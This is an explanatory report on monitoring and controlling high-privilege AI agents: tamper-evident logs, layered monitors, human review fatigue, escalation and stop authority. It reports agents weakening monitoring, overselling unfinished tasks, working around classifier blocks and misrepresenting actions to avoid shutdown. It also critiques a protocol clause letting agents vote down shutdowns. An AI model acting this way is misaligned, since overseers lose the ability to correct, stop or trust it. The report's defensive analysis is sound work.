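This rule and the persistence and credential rules described earlier appear in an appendix of proposed extensions, which the paper does not test. In the paper's tests, the core engine gave the right answer in all nine basic cases and reached 94.1% accuracy on a benchmark of 1,400 business scenarios that the team built itself. A typical decision took about 3 milliseconds with 1,000 policies, so simple checks need not slow an agent down. Inspecting content takes longer. A tool that searches text for personal data added about 2.4 seconds on average.

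### Logs that the agent cannot change

All of these checks depend on intact records. The first section described an agent that deleted firewall logs because somebody asked it to tidy up. The Five Eyes agencies recommend isolating agents in environments with no write access to logs, and holding any log-deletion request until a person has reviewed it. But according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite.

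The distributor's agent manages access rights, so it could give an account permission to edit the logs even if the agent itself has no such permission. The logs therefore need to be stored in a system whose permissions the agent does not administer.

A log should also be tamper-evident, so that any later change leaves a trace. The usual technique is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and even a tiny change in the data produces a different hash. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), every entry contains a sequence number, the previous entry's hash, and its own hash, which is calculated from the other two and the entry's contents. If somebody edits entry 50, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 51, and if somebody deletes it, the sequence numbers skip from 49 to 51.

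An attacker who controls the whole log can get round this by recalculating every fingerprint from entry 50 onwards. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets operators copy the latest fingerprint to an outside store that nobody can overwrite. That store needs an independent operator because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, an append-only log inside the same trust domain still requires outsiders to trust whoever runs it.

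Even a perfect hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log outside the agent's software flagged all 28. The sample is small and the researchers chose the faults, so the separate log's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform against real attackers. But the hash chain missed the omissions for a general reason, which is that leaving an action out doesn't change the fingerprints of the entries that remain.

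Designers of secure logs often don't try to ensure that every event is recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a working system that makes changes to recorded events detectable, but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) raises the more practical question of whether a log stays complete and fast when the system is busy, as it is likely to be during an incident.

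Raghav and colleagues recommend looking for gaps by listing every path by which an agent can affect anything outside its boundary. The company then marks each path as passing through the gate, blocked, or knowingly accepted as a risk. The distributor's list would include the contractor's scheduling tool, which somebody connected in June without telling anyone.

Complete logs are large and often contain sensitive data. The agencies recommend storage methods that reduce volume without losing critical information. *aiAuthZ* erases the contents of entries after a set period but keeps their fingerprints and the decisions, so the company can still verify the chain. It can show, for example, that the agent asked to open a file in March and that the gate blocked it, but not what else the request contained.

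### Why use several monitors

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend multiple independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports and system logs against each other. Independence matters because it makes the monitors less likely to miss the same attack. If two monitors each miss one attack in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, about one attack in a hundred will get past both. But if both read the same log and an attack is missing from it, both will miss that attack.

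Monitors can use different sources of data. The distributor could compare the gate's log, the access system's own record and the network traffic. An agent that bypasses the gate won't appear in the gate's log, but it will probably appear in the other two. Monitors can also use different methods. Raghav and colleagues describe one detector that looks for exact text, such as a command to erase a disk, and another that uses a language model to judge the purpose of a request. The exact-text detector is fast and predictable, but a slight rewording defeats it. The language model can recognise a reworded attack, but it may be open to manipulation because an attacker may have written the text it reads.

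Who administers the monitors matters as much as the technology they use. Three monitors that all depend on one administrator's account can fail together, and in this company an AI agent has the power to change that account. At least one monitor should be administered by people whose access the agent cannot change.

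## How reliable is the monitoring, and can people keep up with it?

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. If the monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 830 hours, which is full-time work for more than 100 people.

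The company can add a second check that examines only the flagged actions. If this check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, the workload becomes manageable:

| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 9 | 8.1 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Review time per day | about 830 hours | about 9 hours |
| Share of alarms that are true | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 13 |
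| Harmful actions missed | 1 of 10 | about 2 of 10 |

These figures assume that the two checks err independently, meaning that an error by the first check on an action doesn't make an error by the second more likely. This assumption is optimistic for false alarms. If the electricity distributor's agent closes 40 accounts at midnight because a contract has ended, the first check may flag this because it is unusual, and the second may flag it for the same reason. If the second check kept 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 3,000 would remain, and reviewing them would take 250 hours.

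Shared blind spots do less damage in this arrangement, because a harmful action that the first check misses never reaches the second. If both checks had exactly the same blind spots, the company would miss one harmful action a day instead of two. Shared blind spots matter more for the monitors in the previous section, which run in parallel so that either can raise the alarm.

The result also depends on how common harm is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents and found that less dramatic misbehaviour is much more common than ten in a million. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task done. If 2% of sessions were bad, about two-thirds of the example monitor's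 alarms would be true. But the judges that produced these rates can also make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of sessions, those errors would make up about half of either figure.

The distributor has few alarms to review, but it may struggle to keep its reviewers alert. If its agent makes 400 access changes a day, a 1% false alarm rate means four false alarms a day, or 20 minutes of work. If one change in 100,000 is harmful, as in the example, the engineers on duty will see a harmful change about once every 250 days and dismiss about 1,000 false alarms in that time.

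### What tests have measured

Most of the published figures concern coding agents. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier decides whether risky actions may go ahead, so the user does not have to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a one-token answer and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first flags. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls from its own staff's sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

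*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same system on 128 harder prompts, written so that the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. It examined 253 resulting actions that changed something.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area with fixed limits, and a separate agent reviews each request to act outside it. In an internal snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, and only three of the seven refusals ended with a question to the user.

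Anthropic also checks the agents its staff use after they have acted. Its April 2026 report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview describes one monitor that reads what the agents write, including their reasoning text, and another that also reads the material they were given. A second stage filters out common false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers the narrower problem of agents that claim success after failing. It compares an AI judge with a small statistical detector that uses the words in the transcript.

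| Monitor | Tested by | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, staff use | Anthropic | 83% | 0.4% | One-token answer per checked action, longer reasoning if flagged |
| Claude Code auto mode, ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues | 19% overall, 30% of those it examined | 32% of those it examined | As above |
| Codex Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues | 90% of invented cases of overreach | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | One model review for each request to leave the sandbox |
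| Monitor of reasoning text and outputs | Anthropic | 96% of stealthy test runs, 72% of invented reasoning texts | 1.2% of all traffic flagged, rightly or wrongly | Large-model review, plus researchers' time |
| Detector of false success | *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | 72% | Half of its alarms were false | Little computing, but people read one run in ten |

Auto mode's two stages work much like the two checks in the opening example. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage then kept about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the true ones, even though both stages read the same input. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

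In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. At the distributor, an agent could similarly treat a work order saying "sort out the contractors' access" as authority to delete every contractor's account.

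This helps explain why the same system did so badly in Ji and colleagues' test, where every task was ambiguous about scope or risk. They attribute the gap to the different workload and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. But more than a third of the actions in their test never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets an agent edit files inside its own project without a check. An agent that couldn't use the normal command often edited a file to get the same effect. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since that test in April 2026, so the current miss rate may be lower. The test gives the distributor a reason to write work orders that name the accounts and rights involved.

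OpenAI's low false alarm figure has a different problem, which is that it treats users' approvals as correct. Trębacz and colleagues counted how often the reviewer agreed with approvals that users had already given. If users approve too readily, some of the reviewer's refusals were correct, and in some cases where it agreed, both the reviewer and the user were wrong.

When each method flagged 10% of the runs, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the best AI judge found only 13%, so the more expensive monitor isn't always better. How often the detector's alarms are right depends on how common false successes are. Its results imply that about 7% of the test runs were false successes and that about half of its alarms were right. If only one run in 1,000 were a false success, the same detector would be right about once in every 75 alarms.

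The same caution applies to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which examined 510 alarms in four combinations of monitor and benchmark and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% were false. The share of false alarms would probably be much higher in ordinary work, where harmful runs are rarer than in a benchmark.

Yan and colleagues found that true and false alarms often had similar scores, so raising the score needed to trigger an alarm could not separate them cleanly. They instead trained a program on runs known to be safe and used it to put the most likely false alarms first in the review queue. If reviewers had time for only 5% of the alarms, this method found a third more false alarms than the best existing method they tested. The program does not dismiss alarms itself, so a person still has to review them. A company could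 also reverse the order so that reviewers start with the alarms least likely to be false.

All of these rates are also for agents that aren't trying to get past their monitors. People who know a monitor's weak points can often get past it, and a capable agent with the same knowledge might too.

### How much the monitor reads

A detection rate applies only to the actions the monitor reads, and reading everything is expensive, so Anthropic samples some of its traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's own document, describes two monitors. One reads all the reasoning text from the most common agent set-ups. The other reads 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding set-ups, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which an agent appears to use tools.

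A monitor with a 90% detection rate would have about one chance in 550 of catching a single harmful action in that last group. Sampling works better for long tasks, because a monitor that reads the twentieth step can also read the 19 before it. If a task has 20 tool calls and the monitor samples a quarter of them, the chance that it reads at least one is over 99%. The alarm may still come too late. The distributor's agent could lock out the control room with its third call, and a monitor that first sampled the eighth would not see the lockout until five calls later.

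The blog also reports that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says Anthropic has expanded this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. A company with one or two highest-tier agents has an easier choice, since 400 access changes a day are few enough to check in full.

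### How well people review

Automation bias and alert fatigue weaken human review. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention from handling too many alerts, most of them false.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment relevant to both questions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

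About 17% of testers refused the dangerous request when it came early in a session, but only about 5% refused it after 50 or more earlier requests. The decline looks like alert fatigue. Automation bias is a plausible reason that so few refused even early on, when they had seen too few requests to be fatigued.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than a developer at work. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces such requests. Its figures from real use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless and deserve approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, which is more worrying. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of internal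 users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything.

The experiment also provides rare evidence that people and AI monitors tend to miss the same dangerous commands. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused six of the 116 that it let through, compared with about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a hurried person clicking through requests adds little protection.

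People seem to review an agent's work better when they can judge a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of them probably reject a plan because they want different work, not because they have spotted a danger. Still, the distributor's engineer, who reads a complete switching plan, seems more likely to catch a danger than a colleague who approves 400 access changes one by one.

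Srikumar and Nguyen describe cybersecurity analysts who face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones. They also cite a finding that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, but burnout can have many causes, so the figure does not measure how much false alarms contribute. Yan and colleagues cite more direct research (Chancey and colleagues, 2017) to support the claim that repeated false warnings can erode trust and make people less willing to respond to the next one.

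The distributor could test its reviewers by slipping an improper but harmless access request into the queue every few weeks and recording whether anyone approves it. This would also give the engineers something to find more often than once every 250 days.

### What reviewers can find out in practice

Even attentive reviewers can lack the information they need, as Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026. They observed a computational biology laboratory whose staff give agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks and then study the results. They also interviewed people who build, use and study agents.

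Passi and Singh argue that oversight has four components: knowledge of what the system can do, observation of what it does, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. In the systems they observed, developers tended to provide the means of intervention, such as a pause button, but neglect the knowledge and observation people need to tell when to use it.

**Auditing**, which they define as reviewing the work after the agent has finished, can miss errors if it covers only the result. One agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers found the error only when they traced the agent's steps. Similarly,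 the distributor's agent might close the right number of accounts but choose them by the wrong rule, and counting the closed accounts would not reveal the error.

Tracing the steps takes time. In another study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to work out which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart. To check that one answer, a reviewer would have had to read about as much text as a research paper contains.

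**Real-time monitoring** poses the same problem and leaves less time to solve it. A laboratory researcher used a simple graph to check whether an agent was analysing a fly's walk correctly. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the two lines on the graph should too, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. Passi and Singh recommend a few cues of this kind rather than a scrolling log of everything. However, the graph can miss some errors. When an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from 0 and another that counts from 1, every label can shift by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

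**Steering** means setting the agent's instructions and limits before it starts. The laboratory's staff disagreed about how much to specify. With brief instructions, the agent had to make its own assumptions, some of them wrong. But when the scientists wrote detailed instructions, they did much of the thinking themselves and could no longer tell whether the agent was competent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, but detailed ones cost more because they used more tokens. The distributor needs an agent that works safely more than it needs a fair test of the agent's abilities, so it has good reason to prefer detailed instructions.

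This fieldwork is built around revealing cases and doesn't measure how often oversight fails. It also took place in a laboratory rather than a control room. That probably makes the findings more worrying for the distributor, because the scientists were experts in the task and could examine a run after it had finished, while an engineer with an access alarm may have only minutes to respond.

### Has monitoring kept pace with agents' powers?

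Srikumar and Nguyen argue that it hasn't, using the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and checking compliance. Logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive. Even a bank willing to pay would find the records scattered among suppliers who don't share them.

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, although tiered checks like those in the first section can reduce that cost a great deal. Monitoring also requires expert judgement. When the bank's monitor flags the agent's decision about a client, a reviewer has to determine whether it was defensible or discriminatory, and being quick at sorting alerts doesn't qualify someone to do that.

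Srikumar and Nguyen cite a rise in the share of "action" tools, from 27% to 65% in 16 months, as evidence that agents' powers are growing. The figures come from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and sorted them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the agent.

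The percentages describe estimated use, not the number of tools. Stein estimated use from download counts for 3,854 packages containing 42,498 tools, and did not observe whether agents called the tools after download. The estimates therefore include popular packages that nobody runs and omit private tools, such as those a bank builds for itself. Software-related tools make up 90% of the downloads, so the trend may be weak evidence about banking or electricity.

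"Action" is also a broad category that covers both editing a file and sending a payment, and Stein found that most action tools support medium-stakes work. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These tools give the agent whatever access the logged-in user has, so they can affect privileges more than their label suggests. The figure is good evidence that agents increasingly act rather than just read, but it doesn't show that the share of high-privilege agents rose at the same rate.

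It also cannot show that monitoring has fallen behind, because nobody has a matching figure for monitoring. For that claim, Srikumar and Nguyen rely on the cost argument and examples of failures. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests more on a judgement about the industry than on a measured trend.

They recommend that companies borrow a technique from network security and log a sample of agents' activity, as engineers do when they record one packet in 1,000. They also want a shared format for agents' records, showing which model ran, which tools it used and which data it opened. Sampling suits attacks that generate a lot of traffic, but it is wrong for the distributor's agent, which could do its worst damage with one change to one account. A shared format would help more, because the distributor could then compare its records with the supplier's.

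### Can AI reviewers absorb the load?

If people can't read all of an agent's output, other AI systems might be able to. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that coding agents quickly produce more code than people can check thoroughly, and proposes automated review as one of several safeguards.

The evidence that automated monitoring saves labour is strong. With Auto-review, Codex stopped to ask a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the first pass of Anthropic's search of past records flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 767,000 hours to review them, or more than 400 years of one person's working time. The search still found a January incident only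 in August, because it examined old records instead of monitoring activity as it happened.

There is also some evidence that AI review is safer than the human review it replaces. Besides the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what. The sample also contained only flagged sessions, and a model graded them.

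A large part of auto mode's appeal is that its false alarms take up little of people's time. When it blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way to do the job, and nobody spends five minutes on it. But trying a second route after a refusal is also a classic sign of trouble, and this harmless rerouting makes that sign harder to interpret. Anthropic tells the agent to look for a safer method and not to work around the block, and stops it after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. For an agent that can change access rights, even three attempts may be too many.

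AI reviewers also can't judge actions that are never sent to them, such as those Codex takes inside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers misled the reviewer into approving a command, and they warn that the system isn't guaranteed to stop an agent that hides its intentions behind a harmless-looking request.

The most serious limit is the independence assumption from the start of this section. Anthropic acknowledges in its April report that models can supervise one another only if their failures are independent, which is doubtful when the agent and its reviewer come from the same developer or share training data. To check, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from its training and testing, choosing a substantial minority of them by methods that did not depend on the models' scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate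 tampering. This is reassuring about common errors but less so about rare ones, which tens of hours of reading could easily miss. Simple rules that don't involve a model help, and a reviewer from a different developer may too.

Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves rather than rely on auto mode alone. The distributor can follow this advice without taking up too much staff time. An AI reviewer can check all 400 of the day's access changes, while an engineer decides the five or so that affect control-room logins or administrators' rights. With so few to decide, the engineer has time to open each work order and phone the person who wrote it.

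## Who must act on an alarm, and how quickly?

An alarm about a high-privilege agent should restrict the agent at once and then reach a person who can decide what to do next. Speed matters because an agent can make one wrong decision and then base further actions on it, as a software engineer warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). The electricity distributor's agent normally makes about 400 access changes a day, or one every three or four minutes. If it went wrong and made one change a second, it could make 300 in the five minutes an engineer might need to reach a screen and read the alert.

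Software therefore has to act first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Once the permissions are restricted, the five minutes the engineer takes to respond only delay the company's routine access changes.

The agencies also recommend tested incident procedures, but they set no time limits. The times in this example for the distributor are illustrative:

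| Step | Trigger | What it can decide | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic restriction | Any alarm | Block the action and make the agent read-only | 1 second | If the monitor itself fails, the gate blocks everything |
| Engineer on duty | Any automatic restriction | Lift the restriction, keep it or stop the agent | 5 minutes | The agent stops and the incident lead's phone rings |
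| Incident lead | A serious alarm, or no answer from the engineer | Stop connected agents, disconnect suppliers, call in staff | 10 minutes | The call goes to the responsible executive |
| Responsible executive | A critical incident, or no answer from the lead | Shut down wider systems, notify authorities, keep the agent out of service | 30 minutes | A named deputy takes over with the same powers |
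| Board | A critical incident, or a failure of the stop mechanism | Question management, order an independent investigation, set conditions for the agent's return | Chair told within 12 hours | The company secretary calls the deputy chair |

If no one responds at a given step, the agent stays restricted or stopped. Emergency decisions are made without waiting for the board, because directors meet only a few times a year and can't run a control room overnight.

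The path also needs severity levels, so that a blocked request for the wrong file doesn't wake an executive. The distributor could use three:

- **Minor:** the gate blocked an unusual action and nothing changed.
- **Serious:** the agent made an improper change that staff can reverse, or tried to get around a refusal.
- **Critical:** the incident affects the power supply, control-room access, the logs or the stop mechanism, or nobody can tell how far it has spread.

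The last condition is important because early information is usually poor. Anyone on the path should be able to raise the level, but only the incident lead or someone more senior should be able to lower it, because otherwise a tired engineer could end an incident by relabelling it.

These roles should belong to more than one part of the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code of practice requires developers of general-purpose AI models to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code doesn't bind the distributor, but the same division would suit the company. The executive would own the risk, a separate team would provide support and monitoring, internal auditors would check both, and the board would oversee them all.

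### Waiting for an answer

Denial by default means that an action goes ahead only if something has explicitly allowed it. A lost message, a crashed monitor or an unanswered phone call then has the same effect as a refusal.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) builds this rule into a design with five parts, or planes. A reasoning plane decides what the agent may do, and the other four enforce that decision on the network, in the identity system, on the machine where the agent runs, and in the data it can reach. An action proceeds only if every plane involved confirms that it has done its part.

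The reasoning plane can interrupt an agent in several ways. "Narrow" lets the agent continue with fewer permissions, which is how the distributor's automatic restriction would work. "Escalate" suspends the agent and sends the decision, with its context, to a higher authority such as a person. The agent resumes only after that authority answers, and the answer need not be yes or no. For example, an engineer could let the agent finish reading the staff records but not close any accounts.

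Tallam's "escalate" operation has no time limit. An unanswered request doesn't count as permission, but it also doesn't pass to anyone else, so an agent could wait all weekend for somebody on holiday. "Defer" has a deadline, after which the system reconsiders and often pauses or escalates. The distributor could attach a similar deadline to each escalation and send the request to the incident lead if nobody answers within five minutes.

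"Pause" is riskier because it can have a timeout, after which the agent resumes. That is reasonable when the agent is waiting for a routine check to finish, but dangerous when the pause is meant to give a person time to object. Tallam's trial version of the policy engine made decisions in a few millionths of a second, but the paper includes no test of the whole system with live agents.

Who receives the request matters as much as the deadline. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives an example approval rule with four fields: who, what, when and how. After an agent drafts an email, the person who started the task must approve it through a set channel. The rule has no time limit, and the person who started the task would be a poor choice of approver for the distributor. Someone who wrote a vague work order may not notice that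 the agent has misread it, and may have gone home before the request arrives.

### AIGA's approval flow

Aylward's AIGA protocol, the proposal whose tiers appeared in the first section, sends many decisions to an outside body called the Authority. A protected program, the kernel, sits between the agent and its tools, and the agent cannot modify it. For an agent in T3, the tier that includes critical infrastructure, an approval works like this:

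1. The agent attempts a critical operation, and the kernel intercepts it.
2. The kernel looks for a saved policy that already permits the operation. If it finds one, the operation goes ahead.
3. Otherwise, the kernel asks the Authority and holds the operation.
4. The Authority checks its policies and a risk score, then answers "allow", "deny" or "defer to human".
5. The kernel enforces the answer and logs it.

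As with Tallam's "escalate", the flow sets no deadline for the human's answer.

A T3 agent that loses contact with the Authority may keep working for five minutes before it must enter restricted mode. A T2 agent gets an hour, and a T4 agent can't work offline at all. The five minutes keep a brief network fault from halting a critical service, but they are also long enough for the 300 changes in the earlier example if a saved policy permits them. The distributor could prevent this by never saving approvals for access changes. Each change would then need a new decision, and none could go through offline.

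Aylward defines restricted mode in two ways. In the rules for working offline, the agent may still carry out "pre-approved safe operations" and communicate with the Authority. In the list of shutdown modes, it may only communicate with the Authority and wait for instructions. The difference is minor for an agent that manages accounts but could be serious for one that controls machinery.

### When stopping an agent causes harm

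A fail-safe state is the condition a system enters when something goes wrong, chosen to do the least harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and hand uncertain cases to people. They also recommend "graceful degradation", in which a system keeps some functions working when others fail. These recommendations can conflict when an agent runs a physical process, because the process continues after the agent stops.

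Suppose the distributor had let its agent operate the circuit breakers. To free a line for repair, the agent moves three districts onto a second line and then connects a third line to share the load. If someone stops the agent between those two steps, the second line may overload, and its protective equipment may cut off all three districts. Either finishing or reversing the sequence would have been safer.

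A company that runs such an agent has to decide in advance whether "stop" means hold, finish or go back at each stage. It also needs a backup that can take over, such as a simple controller with fixed rules or an engineer who knows the current position of every breaker. The distributor avoids most of this difficulty because its agent only proposes switching plans, and an engineer partway through a plan can finish it without the agent.

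Freezing access rights is usually safe, but if the agent has already locked out the control room, the freeze would preserve the lockout. The distributor therefore needs a few emergency accounts that work without the normal access system and that the agent can't see or change.

### Who holds stop authority

At least one person on every shift should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. At the distributor, that would be the engineer on duty, and the incident lead and the responsible executive would have the same power. Requiring two people to agree would prevent some mistaken stops but delay necessary ones.

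Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. In AIGA, the company that runs an agent can trigger an emergency stop on its own, but restarting it requires a token from the Authority, which may attach new restrictions. This makes sense for the distributor too, because a mistaken restart could repeat the incident, whereas staff can cover for a mistaken stop by managing accounts by hand for a few hours. The distributor could require two people to approve a restart, including one from outside the team that runs the agent.

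People also have to feel free to use their power to stop an agent. Timothy Laseter, a professor quoted in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), worries that companies will hide weaknesses if reporting them leads automatically to punishment. Similarly, within a company, an engineer who is reprimanded for stopping an agent over a false alarm will probably hesitate the next time.

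The agent must be unable to alter the stop mechanism. The Five Eyes agencies advise companies to bar agents from changing their own privileges, and warn that some AI systems may misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown. But the distributor's agent could disable the mechanism without changing its own privileges or trying to deceive anyone. If it closed the duty engineer's account because a staff record wrongly listed her as having left, her stop button would no longer work. The people who can stop the agent therefore need separate credentials for that purpose, in a system the agent doesn't administer. The stop should also block the agent's requests at the gate, cancel its keys and cut its network connection.

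A supplier may also be able to stop the agent. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers of certain powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene, according to Buie-Moltz. The distributor could lose the agent without warning in such a shutdown, so its staff have to be able to work without it at any time.

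The agencies recommend regularly testing incident plans and the teams that carry them out. For the distributor, a useful drill would start with an unannounced false alarm on a night shift and measure the time until the agent's last action, not just until somebody presses the button, because the agent may have queued tasks or created sub-agents that continue after the main program stops. In some drills, the first person on the escalation path should not answer. In others, staff should work without the phone network, since a power cut could affect it.

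### Should agents be able to vote down a shutdown?

AIGA's voting clause lets a fleet of T3 or T4 agents reject a valid shutdown order by a vote of more than about 75% and then enter restricted mode. Aylward is concerned about a real danger, that a hijacked Authority could shut down a hospital's agents. But AIGA already requires signatures from several regions for a fleet-wide shutdown, so an attacker would have to compromise more than one region before the vote made any difference.

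The vote's 75% threshold also gives less protection than it appears to. Suppose a fleet has 20 agents, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking a genuine shutdown order for an attack. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least 16 would make this mistake would be less than one in a trillion. But if all 20 run the same model with the same instructions, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance could be close to 10%. Cryptographic signatures don't prevent this, because they only prove which agents voted.

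People most need the power to stop the agents when they no longer trust the agents' judgement, but this clause makes the stop depend on that judgement. An attacker who had manipulated the agents could use the vote to keep them running. The clause also conflicts with Aylward's own principle that critical decisions remain with humans.

It may not achieve its purpose. If restricted mode allows only communication with the Authority, the hospital loses the agents' services anyway, and the agents must wait for instructions from the body they have just judged untrustworthy. If restricted mode allows safe operations to continue, the hospital keeps some services, but the agents have overruled a valid order to stop.

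The clause covers commands from the Authority and doesn't mention the operator's own emergency stop. A company that adopted AIGA should keep its emergency stop outside the clause. If a suspicious order came from outside, the company could have a person confirm it through a separate channel while the agents stay limited to a short list of safe operations. This would protect the hospital without giving the agents a veto.

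### Telling the authorities

Some incidents start a legal clock as well as an internal one. The deadlines vary, and so does the event that starts them:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | What starts the clock | Does an agent's error count without an intruder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Becoming aware of the incident | Yes, if it causes a listed harm |
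| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 15 for serious harm to health, rights or property | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | Yes, if it causes a listed harm; otherwise unclear |
| NIS2, the EU's cyber security directive | Energy companies and other important services | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report in a month | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Yes, if the effects are serious enough |
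| DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major and at most 24 after becoming aware; further reports at 72 hours and a month | Classification and awareness | Yes, if it qualifies as major |
| US securities rule | Companies listed in the United States | 4 business days | Deciding that a cyber incident is material | Possibly; accidents can count, but the event must be "unauthorized" |
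| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering the incident | Yes, in some cases, such as a loss of control that injures someone |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier AI models | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred | Yes, in some cases |

The rows for DORA, the US securities rule and the two state laws show the rules as adopted between 2023 and 2025, so companies should check for later amendments. The duties under New York's law are due to begin in January 2027.

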